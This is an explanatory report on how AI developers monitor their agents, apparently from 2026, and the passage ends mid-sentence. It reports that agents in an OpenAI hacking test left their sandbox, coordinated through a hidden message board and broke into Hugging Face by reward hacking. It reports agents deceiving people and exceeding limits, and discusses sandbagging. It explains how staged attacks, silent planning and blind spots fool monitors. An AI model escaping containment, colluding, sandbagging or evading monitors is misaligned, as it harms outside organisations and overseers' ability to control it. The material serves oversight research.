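A METR researcher tested Anthropic's agent monitoring more directly by spending several weeks inside the company acting as a misbehaving AI model. In its June progress report, METR (2026) says the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. However, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately if they had also been able to read the researcher's notes and brainstorming. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to disable or fool the monitors.

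The test is reassuring only as long as models have to write down their plans and monitors can read them. A person can plan an attack silently, so the researcher's success shows what the monitors might miss if a model could do the same. OpenAI's experience with GPT-6 Astra suggests that models are getting better at planning silently, although the result may not apply to other companies' models.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), based on an unredacted version of the report on Opus 4.6, found that the report generally presented the evidence clearly but would benefit from more analysis in places.

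Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the August assessment for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They call their review relatively lightweight because they relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions during the publication process. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the blogger thezvi writes that METR questioned the report's methodology but agreed that the risk is low.

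A reviewer who sees only the company's report can judge whether its evidence supports its conclusions. To find a logging failure that the company has missed, the reviewer would need access to the monitoring system and its records. Anthropic has announced greater access for independent evaluators, and Jurkovic and colleagues expect future reviews to have different terms.

METR had much more access for a separate assessment of whether AI could dangerously accelerate AI research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If agents take over more of this work, they will produce more transcripts for people to review.

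## Testing monitors with staged attacks: how catch rates are estimated

Companies know of too few real escape attempts to measure a monitor's catch rate on them. When Anthropic ran the large search of old transcripts described earlier, it found all four incidents it already knew about. Four out of four is consistent with a true catch rate from about 51% to 100%. Even that range is too favourable if the known incidents helped Anthropic decide what to search for.

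Known cases also exclude attempts that nobody noticed, so a catch rate based on them would be too high. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 had found certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of the responses it checked, and no overtly malicious ones. We can't tell from this how many the monitoring missed. METR has collected 44 incidents of agent misbehaviour, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*, but we can't tell how many others went unnoticed. If one transcript in a million contains an attempt, researchers would have to search about 100 million transcripts, without missing any attempts, to collect 100.

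Companies therefore use staged attacks. The method comes from AI control, the study of safeguards meant to work even if a model tries to defeat them.

### How testers build and score the attacks

A red team of people, AI models or both acts as a misaligned agent. It follows an attack policy, such as misbehaving in every run or waiting for an unusually good opportunity. Testers then give the monitor the resulting transcripts, along with transcripts of ordinary work.

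For its February risk report, Anthropic used several kinds of staged attack. In some, an AI model made up the results of the agent's actions. In others, people took real transcripts in which the agent had a good opportunity to do harm and edited them to show the agent taking it. Anthropic has also tested its monitors on "model organisms", models that researchers train to misbehave.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February describes tests in which METR gave agents a second task to carry out alongside an ordinary one. Another model, the monitor, read the agents' actions and flagged any agent that seemed to be pursuing something else. The monitor's accuracy depended on how capable it was relative to the agent. A catch rate therefore applies to a particular pairing of monitor and agent, and a company that upgrades its agents but keeps the same monitor has to measure the rate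 again.

Testers can use ordinary transcripts to find the alarm threshold that matches the audit budget. Suppose a monitor scores 10,000 ordinary transcripts and 200 staged attacks, and people can read 1% of ordinary traffic. The testers set the threshold so that 100 ordinary transcripts score above it, then count how many staged attacks also score above it. The table shows invented results for three budgets.

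| Share of ordinary transcripts people can read | Ordinary transcripts above the threshold | Staged attacks above the threshold | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 170 | 85% |
| 1% | 100 | 150 | 75% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 90 | 45% |

Every row describes the same monitor, so a catch rate means little without its false-positive rate. In Anthropic's February system, the monitor raised about 10,000 flags a week, while a researcher read summaries and about 20 full transcripts. The catch rates Anthropic reported are for the monitor at the setting that produced those flags, and Anthropic had not tested the filter applied to them afterward.

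When the audit budget is small, estimating the threshold for human review requires a very large sample of ordinary traffic. In the earlier false-alarm example, people could read 500 of 10 million transcripts, or 0.005%. A sample of 10,000 ordinary transcripts would contain, on average, 0.5 above the threshold, too few to estimate it. A sample of a million would contain about 50.

The ordinary sample may also contain undetected misconduct. If it does, the transcripts showing it will probably score among the highest, and the testers will set the threshold too high. The measured catch rate will then be lower than the monitor could achieve at the same true false-positive rate.

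### How much a hundred attacks can show

Suppose a monitor catches 85 of 100 staged attacks. Another 100 attacks of the same kind would probably give a slightly different number. A 95% interval expresses this uncertainty. If testers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true catch rate. One standard formula, the Wilson interval, is

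(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of attacks caught, n is the number of attacks, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.85 and n = 100, the interval runs from about 77% to 91%. Halving its width takes about four times as many attacks. If the monitor caught 340 of 400, the interval would be about 81% to 88%.

The next table applies the formula to Anthropic's February results.

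| Staged attacks | Caught | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subtle attacks with simulated results of the agent's actions | 91% of 187 | 86% to 94% |
| Simple attacks from the UK AI Security Institute | 100% of 37 | 91% to 100% |
| Attacks from researchers linked to Apollo Research | 98% of 46 | 89% to nearly 100% |
| Real transcripts edited by hand | 5 of 5 | 57% to 100% |

The edited transcripts probably resemble real work most closely, but there were only five. A monitor that misses 40% of such attacks would still have about an 8% chance of catching all five.

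These intervals assume that each attack is an independent test, which may not be true. Suppose the 100 attacks consist of 10 scenarios with 10 similar runs each. If the monitor tends to catch either all or none of the runs in a scenario, the 100 runs contain little more information than 10. Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ (rho), which is 0 if runs in the same scenario are no more alike than other runs, and 1 if the monitor always treats them the same way. With m runs per scenario, the effective number of attacks is

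n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 100 runs give about as much information as 18 independent ones, and the interval around 85% widens to roughly 63% to 95%. For a more precise estimate, testers should therefore write new scenarios before repeating existing ones.

### Why the average can mislead

Suppose the 100 attacks include 80 of one kind and 20 of another, and the monitor catches all of the first kind but only 5 of the second. The average catch rate is 85%, but an attacker who always picks the second kind faces a catch rate of 25%. The interval of 77% to 91% doesn't account for this difference, because it covers only the uncertainty from sampling the same mixture of attacks.

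The average also depends on the mix of attacks the testers chose. With 20 attacks of the first kind and 80 of the second, the same monitor would average 40%. Twenty attacks are too few to measure the lower catch rate well, since catching 5 out of 20 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%.

Published results vary even more than this. The table shows some of the tests in Anthropic's April 2026 risk update on Claude Mythos Preview. Unlike the earlier monitor, the later one wrote out its own reasoning before giving a verdict.

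| Kind of test | Earlier monitor | Later monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Attacks by people in an internal exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real transcripts of reckless or insecure behaviour | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Attacks by AI models, in groups | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 |
| Medium-effort attacks by a METR researcher, by strategy | 5 of 10 | 7.5 of 10 |
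| The METR researcher's best strategy | about 0% | about 0% |

Some of the differences between the two monitors amount to a single transcript and could easily be chance. But the difference between the top and bottom rows is too large to be chance, since the later monitor caught every synthetic transcript and almost none of the attacks that used the best human strategy.

Anthropic acknowledges that some strategies could make the catch rate very low if a model knew them, but thinks its models are unlikely to find such strategies and use them competently without being told about them. Its argument therefore depends on how well a model can choose strategies on its own.

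Some evidence suggests that models are bad at choosing attack strategies. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* (2026) describes how METR's researcher collected 16 strategies that worked against Anthropic's monitoring and 16 that did not. Anthropic's best internal models did little better than chance at telling them apart. In the April tests, the monitor also caught nearly all groups of attacks by AI models, even though METR had told the models about the best strategy in varying detail.

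The effect of poor choices is easy to calculate in the example with two kinds of attack. If q is the chance that the attacker picks the kind that the monitor usually misses, the catch rate is

q × 25% + (1 − q) × 100%

An attacker that can't tell the two kinds apart, and so picks either with equal probability, has a 62.5% chance of being caught. If it picks correctly 90% of the time, the chance is 32.5%. The monitor's catch rate would therefore fall as models got better at choosing, even if the monitor did not change, so published catch rates can become out of date without anyone noticing.

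80,000 Hours also reports the METR researcher's view that Anthropic's monitoring might well miss any single harmful act, but that a misaligned model would need many acts to achieve much and would probably be caught within days or weeks. If each act had an independent 25% chance of being caught, a model would have only about a 6% chance of completing ten acts undetected. This calculation does not apply to a strategy that exploits a shared blind spot, like those described earlier, because the monitor would never catch it.

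### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's Frontier Risk Report considered monitoring together with what agents could do and might be inclined to do. METR ran the assessment from 16 February to 16 March 2026 and published the report in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also provided unpublished information about how they used and monitored agents. METR wrote a private report for each company and asked which confidential details it could disclose before writing the public report.

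METR organised the evidence into means, motive and opportunity. To assess means, it used six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges and information from the companies. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June, agents could complete some software projects that would take experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.

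When assessing agents' motives, METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their limits to finish the tasks or appear to. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It gave little weight to synthetic demonstrations of misalignment.

METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many harmful actions, but that they varied in quality and had weaknesses a skilled attacker could exploit.

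METR concluded that agents could plausibly start small rogue deployments but not highly robust ones, meaning that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority. An active investigation is much harder to evade than routine monitoring, because people already suspect something and can compare many kinds of records. METR's conclusion is therefore compatible with routine monitoring having a low chance of noticing the first act.

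The companies could not veto the public report, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its confidential information. They could also remove or anonymise this information, and METR mentioned this only if it considered the removal highly relevant to its conclusions. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. If the report mentions no fault in a company's monitoring, that is only weak evidence that the monitoring had none.

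METR expected agents to be able to run substantially more robust rogue deployments within months, and it tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026. It does not appear to have published a second Frontier Risk Report by November. Its *Featured Research* list, which has entries up to late September, includes only the first. The report METR published on 5 November was about how fast AI development was moving at Anthropic, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026).

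METR and Redwood Research also reviewed OpenAI's monitoring in July and August. They found several new vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI says it has fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers have not verified this.

### Can a model finish a hidden task unnoticed?

Anthropic also tests how well models can carry out attacks without being caught. In SHADE-Arena, a model receives a legitimate main task and a harmful side task, and is told to complete both without looking suspicious. It succeeds if it finishes the side task and a monitor does not flag it.

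In February, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 18% of the time when the monitor could see its written reasoning, and 16% when the model could not reason in writing. Anthropic concluded that a model with similar ability and a real hidden goal would be "overwhelmingly likely to be caught". It added that the test did not provide strong evidence, partly because there were no human results to compare with.

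An 18% success rate does not mean that the monitor caught the other 82%. The model may also have failed at the side task without attracting attention. The success rate is

P(finishes the side task) × (1 − P(flagged | finishes it))

The table shows how very different monitors could produce the same score.

| Side tasks the model finishes | Finished side tasks the monitor flags | Score |
|---|---|---|
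| 20% | 10% | 18% |
| 90% | 80% | 18% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 99% | 0.9% |

A score below 1% could come from an excellent monitor, or from a poor monitor paired with an incompetent agent. Either would be reassuring about the harm the model can do today, but only an excellent monitor would make people likely to notice a failed attempt. If the agent tries the side task, fails and goes undetected, the test counts this as a good result, although in real use the company would have missed a warning.

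Scores from different tests are also hard to compare. *Covert Capabilities*, a third party's notes on Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview, reports that the model succeeded about 4% to 5% of the time and Opus 4.6 between 0% and 3%, though Opus 4.6 had scored 18% in February. *SHADE-Arena*, from the same notes, describes an upgraded monitor, which could explain most of the drop. These notes are a weak source for the exact figures, but they show how changing the test can lower a score.

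Opus 4.6 might also have been capable of more than it showed, because Anthropic used some trial and error with its prompts but did not train the model specifically for the task. The model may also have held back. A well-behaved model might make only a half-hearted attempt because it dislikes the harmful task, while a misaligned one might fail on purpose (known as sandbagging) because a high score could lead its developers to watch it more closely.

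Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a model is good at hiding side tasks. Assume that a model without this ability always scores low, and that a model with it scores high unless it recognises the test and holds back. The table shows how much a low score should lower the 10% estimate.

| Chance that a capable model would hold back | Probability of the ability after a low score |
|---|---|
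| 0% | 0% |
| 10% | about 1% |
| 50% | about 5% |
| 90% | about 9% |

A low score on a test for covert capabilities is almost no evidence that a model lacks them if a capable model would almost certainly recognise the test. Zvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, raises this objection to Anthropic's August claim that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. He thinks the claim is probably true for now, but notes that much of the evidence comes from tests that a model with such capabilities might recognise. Anthropic accepts that several of its other arguments would fail if the claim were false.

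Anthropic tried to reduce the problem in its audits of Mythos Preview by suppressing the model's internal signals of being in a test. Some kinds of misbehaviour then increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, while effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. This is some evidence against the possibility that the model behaves well only when it suspects a test. However, Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose such a model.

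Anthropic also relies on monitoring real use inside the company, where the model has no artificial test to recognise. But ordinary work may rarely involve the unusual situations in which a model would misbehave.

Another test, Subversion Strategy, measures whether a model can misbehave so rarely that testers never see it but users eventually would. A model that misbehaved in one run in 100,000 would have about a 1% chance of misbehaving at least once in 1,000 test runs, but would misbehave about ten times in a million real runs. Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.6 had performed far below its real ability on this test, and put no confidence in the results.

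### Are staged attacks too easy or too hard?

Catch rates overstate safety if staged attacks are easier to notice than real ones, and there is reason to think they are. In February, an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, produced the simple attacks that the monitor, the much newer Claude Opus 4.5, caught every time. METR's finding about relative strength suggests that a stronger attacker would have been caught less often.

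In Anthropic's April results, the later monitor caught all the synthetic transcripts but only 5 of the 7 real ones. The real ones seem harder to catch, but how much harder is very uncertain, because with 7 transcripts the 95% interval for their catch rate runs from about 36% to 92%. The real transcripts showed recklessness and security risks, and an actual escape attempt could look different from those too.

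A typical model told to misbehave may also be a poor stand-in for one that is still misaligned after training. Training penalises open misbehaviour, so a model that keeps a harmful goal throughout is more likely than others to be good at hiding it. Anthropic makes this point about misalignment that appears in many situations.

Redwood Research uses a related argument to challenge what it calls "reliability claims", roughly claims that a model could not hide its misalignment consistently enough to avoid giving itself away. Anthropic and METR rely on such claims. Redwood Research argues that these claims lack strong support from either tests of models' abilities or auditing games, in which researchers look for problems that colleagues have planted in a model.

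Anthropic's own auditing games offer some support for this. Its audits identified the misaligned models in three earlier exercises, although in one of them an automated method found only 7 of 10 planted quirks. In the most recent exercise, researchers chose a harmful behaviour that would be hard to find. The audit missed it, but Anthropic's monitoring detected it. This is a good reason to use both methods, and it suggests that success against easy examples may not carry over to hard ones.

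On the other hand, testers can give attackers help that a real agent would not have. METR's researcher spent three weeks studying Anthropic's monitoring with access to its internal systems. An agent in ordinary use would have to learn how the monitoring worked while doing its assigned job, and trying to do so might reveal its intentions. The people who edited real transcripts by hand chose ones that already offered good opportunities for harm, while a real agent would have to recognise such opportunities itself.

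Instructions to misbehave could bias a test in either direction. They spare the agent the work of forming a plan, but they may also lead it to write openly about its secret side goal. Anthropic checked for the second effect using SHADE-Arena transcripts that it had selected for stealth. A monitor that read only the agent's reasoning flagged 96% of them. It flagged 97% after Anthropic removed direct discussion of the side goal, so it was not relying on such statements.

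The same monitor flagged only 72% of synthetic samples of reasoning about high-stakes work. Some of its misses were cases where the agent considered a harmful action but rejected it. Whether a monitor should flag these depends partly on what it is meant to catch. They would be useful to a company looking for early warnings, and Anthropic says some were clear enough that it would have wanted to catch them. If a company counted only harmful acts, it might exclude these cases and would then publish a higher catch rate for the same monitor.

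These biases affect estimates for different kinds of agent, so averaging the results of AI and human attacks would not cancel them out. Attacks by AI models are probably the best guide to a clumsy attempt by a current agent, and the monitor's catch rate for such an attempt may well be high. The best human attacks are a better guide to an agent that understands the monitoring as well as a skilled person does, and the catch rate for that agent could be close to zero.

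### What companies should publish

As far as GovAI knows, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published anything about their offline monitoring. It argues that outsiders cannot use this information to judge how well the monitoring works overall. Four of its five recommendations are to publish the figures listed at the start: the share of output monitored, the share of staged attacks that reach human review, the share of those that reviewers escalate, and the time lag. The fifth is to make staged attacks similar to those a misaligned model might carry out.

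Multiplying the three shares gives an estimate of the detection probability. In the earlier example, 45 of the 100 staged attacks reached people, who recognised 36 of them. If the company monitors 90% of the relevant activity, the estimate is 0.9 × 0.45 × 0.8, or about 32%. The 95% interval for 36 successes out of 100 is about 27% to 46%, and multiplying this by the 90% coverage gives 25% to 41%.

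The fifth recommendation is the hardest to check, since nobody has a confirmed takeover attempt to compare the staged ones with. Testers can at least check whether staged transcripts look like ordinary ones apart from the harmful act. If another model can tell the two apart by small details, such as oddly tidy files, the monitor may be using the same details, in which case its estimated catch rate will be too high.

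A monitor's overall catch rate can be high even if it does poorly on one kind of attack, so companies would also need to report results for each kind, with the number of attacks and the false-positive rate. But future models could find published weaknesses through search or learn them in training, which is partly why Anthropic withheld some details of the weaknesses in its own monitoring. A company could avoid most of this risk by publishing its lowest catch rate without describing the attack, and by giving the details to an outside evaluator.

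## OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, July 2026: alerts that were seen but not understood

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems. They were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software, and each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. About 1,200 of them found a way to leave each other messages on an internal OpenAI service, and about 700 joined the attack. Around 95% ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

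OpenAI attributes the break-in to reward hacking, meaning the agents looked for unintended ways to get a good score. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied the incident for METR and Redwood Research in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They agree that the agents wanted to cheat, but conclude that the attack was mainly meant to reveal how the automated scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. Many agents were already confident that their task was impossible. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages.

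The agents tried to deceive the automated scorer, but neither investigation found much sign that they were hiding from people. They should therefore have been easier to notice than an AI system attempting a takeover. OpenAI's staff saw signs of the agents' activity three times before the break-in, the first more than six weeks earlier.

### The signals in order

Agents left their first message on the internal service on 12 May, during a training run. On 26 May, agents used the same service to reach the internet. Around that time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and several cases of forbidden internet access. OpenAI acknowledges this observation but does not identify the team or explain what it did with the information.

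On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about a scan of the research network for open connections. Responders traced the scan to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the internal service as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation could continue.

On 5 July, after agents had used the service so heavily that it stopped working, responders found that the agents had gained administrator control of it the day before. The responders discovered an unauthorised administrator account and other changes that amounted to a serious compromise. OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, fixed the weakness it knew about and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed cybersecurity evaluations on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

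The break-in began on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July and disclosed the breach on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. On 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about unusual use of credentials on its own network. This activity was not part of the attack on Hugging Face, but responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the evaluation. The next day they connected the evaluation to the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI disclosed its involvement on 21 July.

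| Signal | What people did with it | Days from the break-in on 11 July | Days until OpenAI made the connection on 20 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May: a team sees messages and internet access | No known action | 46 before | 55 |
| 27 June: network alert | Traced it to the evaluation and left it running | 14 before | 23 |
| 5 July: alert after an outage | Repaired the service and resumed evaluations | 6 before | 15 |
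| 16 July: Hugging Face's disclosure | Asked whether OpenAI's own data was safe | 5 after | 4 |
| 19 July: credential alert | Stopped the evaluation and investigated | 8 after | 1 |

Monitoring covered all three signals before the break-in, and they were logged, flagged and read, but no one recognised what they meant. A company that measured only whether someone had seen the behaviour would have recorded all three as successes.

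The detection lag depends on which event it is measured from. OpenAI's team saw forbidden internet access at about the time it began, but by then the first messages were two weeks old. Administrator control of the internal service went unnoticed for almost nine days. OpenAI took nine days to detect the breach of Hugging Face, and Hugging Face took about two.

A further five and a half hours passed between the alert on 19 July, at 12:03 UTC, and 17:37, when responders began stopping the evaluation. During that time, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters.

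### Why nobody stopped the agents earlier

An alert about hacking is less surprising when it comes from a hacking test. As an invented example, suppose 1% of agent runs involve an attempt to leave the test environment, and 90% of those attempts trigger a network alert. If 0.1% of harmless runs in ordinary coding work trigger the same alert, about 90% of the flagged runs contain a real attempt. If 30% of harmless runs in a hacking test trigger it, only about 3% of the flagged runs do. The same alert could therefore deserve an urgent response in ordinary coding work and very little attention in a hacking test.

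This may explain why the scan on 27 June did not alarm anyone at first. It doesn't explain the decision to continue, because by then the responders knew about the message board and the route into the network. Attacking an assigned target is part of the test, but agents that are supposed to work separately have no legitimate reason to build a way to communicate.

Some staff also did not learn what others had already found. OpenAI says that on 5 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. Yet the team in May had seen an agent using a message board, and the responders had identified one on 27 June. Anyone who had put the three observations together would have seen agents repeatedly crossing the same limits over six weeks.

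The response on 5 July was reasonable for an ordinary security incident. OpenAI closed a hole, preserved the evidence and reported the flaw to the software's developer. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that rebuilding the service also cleared the message board as a side effect. But the agents that had found the hole were still available, and they had the same reasons to look for another.

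The agents started a new board on 8 July. They ran on the research model, which had been in training while the first board existed. OpenAI later searched transcripts from one of the model's training runs and found that serious cases of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Repairing the internal service could not have removed a habit the model had learned.

The alert on 5 July was also partly due to luck. It came because many busy agents had overloaded a service. A single agent working slowly would not have caused an outage, and the administrator account might then have gone unnoticed for much longer than nine days.

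OpenAI's two accounts differ on how much staff could have been expected to notice. The technical report states that some early signals "could have" led to an earlier response, while the accompanying blog post says "should have". The blog post's wording is easier to defend. Axios also put the missed signals in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

### How two companies matched their evidence

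On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, OpenAI contacted it as an ordinary customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company knew yet that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

The credential alert on 19 July led OpenAI's investigators to an account at another company, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. Agents had used this account to store files. On 20 July, the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the files and contacted Hugging Face again.

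Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials while responding to the breach. In its own investigation, it had also found the same Organization 1 storage account and the network name of OpenAI's internal service. One shared credential could have been a coincidence, since the agents had found some of their credentials on the public internet, where others could have found them too. But a match on the credentials, the storage account and the network name was very unlikely unless both companies were looking at the same event.

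Each company had evidence the other lacked. OpenAI had transcripts showing what its agents had done and why, but in mid-July it had no particular reason to search them for an attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face knew that an intruder had taken its credentials, but it could not read the intruder's reasoning or see the test that had prompted the attack.

If Hugging Face had not investigated, OpenAI would still have found the stored credentials on 20 July and known that its agents had them, but Hugging Face could not have confirmed that anyone had used them. OpenAI might have had to search its transcripts for days or weeks to establish what happened. Hugging Face also ended the agents' access six days before OpenAI's alert, so the agents could have continued for longer if it had not responded.

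Hugging Face was one of several outside targets. From 9 July, agents also misused the Organization 1 account and a customer's application hosted by the cloud provider Modal. OpenAI's report does not describe either owner raising an alarm. Targets with smaller security teams, or none, may be much less likely to notice an intruder and keep the evidence.

The connection also depended on the agents continuing to misbehave. Activity against OpenAI's own systems triggered the 19 July alert, after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI would not have had that alert to investigate. Hugging Face might eventually have traced the network name to OpenAI, but that would have taken a different investigation and possibly much more time.

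If a barrier stops an agent from leaving a company's network, outside organisations will usually have no evidence of the attempt, such as suspicious traffic or stolen credentials. The company has to recognise the attempt from its own records, which OpenAI failed to do in May and June.

### Would OpenAI's current monitor have caught it?

OpenAI claims that its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Before the incident, OpenAI ran such monitors on many of its main training runs and on most internal use of coding agents, but not on these evaluations.

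OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. That is a good reason to disable a system that blocks actions, because blocking would lower the scores, but not a monitor that only reads transcripts and alerts staff, since the agents could perform just as well with it running.

The current monitor would plausibly have flagged something in time. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, and one reasoned, "This is arguably unauthorized." More than 50 agents had also joined the main board within a few hours of its first message. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each of them, and its misses were independent, it would have had about a 99.5% chance of flagging at least one.

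The chance would be 10% for a lone agent behaving the same way. The claim could therefore be true of this incident and still be weak evidence of how often the monitor would notice a single attempt by one agent.

OpenAI also tested the monitor on an incident it had already studied. The company says it used what it had learned to improve the monitor's catch rate on the kinds of behaviour involved, for its review of past transcripts. It does not say how much of this improvement went into the monitor it now uses. Good results on the same incident would be expected, so they would be weak evidence that the monitor can catch a new one.

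The large number of agents doesn't solve this problem, because they shared a message board, similar tasks and usually the same model. At a correlation of 0.5, 1,200 such agents provide about as much information as two independent tests, by the formula given earlier for related staged attacks. A better test would use transcripts of misconduct that nobody had consulted while improving the monitor.

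The claim also leaves out false alarms. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these experiments. If 30,000 runs were harmless and the monitor wrongly paged staff about 0.1% of them, staff would have received 30 false alarms. They would have had to pick out the genuine alarm from these, in a test where cheating was common and alarms about hacking were unsurprising.

Even a perfect monitor would only have given staff another opportunity to respond. The alert on 27 June came 14 days before the break-in, and the one on 5 July came 6 days before it. Both gave more warning than the "more than a day" that OpenAI claims for its monitor. The chance of stopping the agents in time is

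P(stopped in time) = P(paged in time) × P(staff stop the agents | paged in time)

OpenAI's claim concerns only the first factor. The second is the chance that staff would act on a signal, and none of the three signals led to a lasting stop. If the signals had been independent, that record would be consistent with a chance of up to about 63% per signal. But the same gaps in communication and understanding affected all three, so the true chance in the summer of 2026 could have been close to zero.

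The best reason to think that staff would have reacted differently to a page from the reasoning monitor is that it might have been easier to understand than a network alert. It could have included an agent's statement that it was going outside its task, while a network alert shows only traffic. But the responders of 27 June let the evaluation continue even after learning about the message board and the route into the network, which were arguably more worrying than a single sentence of reasoning.

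OpenAI also tested a system called auto-review, in which a second model checks certain actions before an agent carries them out. In preliminary experiments on transcripts from the incident, auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run OpenAI tried. Because auto-review can block an action directly, it depends less on how quickly staff respond.

### What a thorough audit cost

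Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research. They accepted no payment from OpenAI but used free credits for its models.

| Resource | Amount |
|---|---|
| Investigators | 3 |
| Days on site | 6 |
| OpenAI researchers they interviewed in some depth | 9 |
| Transcripts | about 1,300, many of them millions of tokens long |
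| Messages and files from the board | more than 70,000 |
| Cost of AI analysis | about $400,000 in API credits |
| Reports that the AI analysts wrote | well over 1,000 pages |

One person working full-time would need more than a century to read the transcripts if they averaged 3 million tokens each, at the reading speed implied by Pistillo and colleagues' estimate for OpenAI's mathematics agents. The investigators therefore relied on AI agents to find patterns and select short passages for them to check.

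The credits come to roughly $300 per transcript, not counting salaries or the time OpenAI's staff spent answering questions and collecting data. At that price, analysing 10 million transcripts would cost about $3 billion, while fifty a week would cost about $15,000 a week. A company could afford this kind of audit for the cases its reviewers already see, but not for all its traffic.

Choosing the right transcripts was also difficult. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that matched known steps of the intrusion. For the third, it searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which added about a thousand more. An audit based only on known steps would have missed most of the agents involved. Wijk and colleagues revised their findings substantially after each new visit.

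The investigators also misread some of what they saw. The agent that started the main board called itself PHASEONE, followed by a number. The name appeared throughout the evidence, but until the third visit the investigators thought it referred to a phase of one of the agents' projects. They were three specialists with expensive AI help, studying a known incident. A reviewer with a few minutes and no reason to expect an attack would probably make many more mistakes of this kind.

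The AI analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They made several errors that the investigators took some time to notice, such as inventing differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reviewing. When an agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless description, one analyst did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst, asked to review the case, suggested that the first might have been too harsh.

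Wijk and colleagues found no specific case of the analysts lying, but were not confident they would have noticed one. Using a different model might have reduced this risk, though not necessarily the ordinary errors. The team still judged that the investigation could not have been done in the available time without AI.

The evidence also had gaps. To see how complete it was, the investigators took 100 random messages and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. The earlier figure of about 10% missing activity comes partly from this check. They also found that agents had altered parts of about 7% of the transcripts, all apparently as small tests, though OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see.

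OpenAI chose to have the investigators examine 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the training incidents in May. The investigators and the company then agreed on seven questions, none of which covered the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, internal investigation or planned fixes. Almost all the transcripts were from 7 July or later. The outside evidence is therefore strong on how the agents behaved during the attack, but the account of who saw the warning signs in May and June comes only from OpenAI.

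### Pausing unless the alarm is false

OpenAI changed what it monitors and its rules for responding. For models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, it now requires monitoring of written reasoning in all training and evaluation runs that involve tools. For models in the class of GPT-6 Astra, it requires this monitoring whenever the model uses tools.

OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor identifying concerning activity. The most severe alerts, such as those about an agent crossing a critical security boundary, page staff at any hour. If those staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on a system that would end an evaluation automatically if nobody answered the page.

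Under the new pause rule, staff should pause an evaluation when they are unsure what the agents are doing. On 27 June, the evaluation continued because staff were unsure.

This makes sense when a missed attempt would cost far more than an unnecessary pause. Let p be the chance that an alert is real, H the harm that a pause would prevent if it is, and C the cost of pausing. Pausing is worthwhile if

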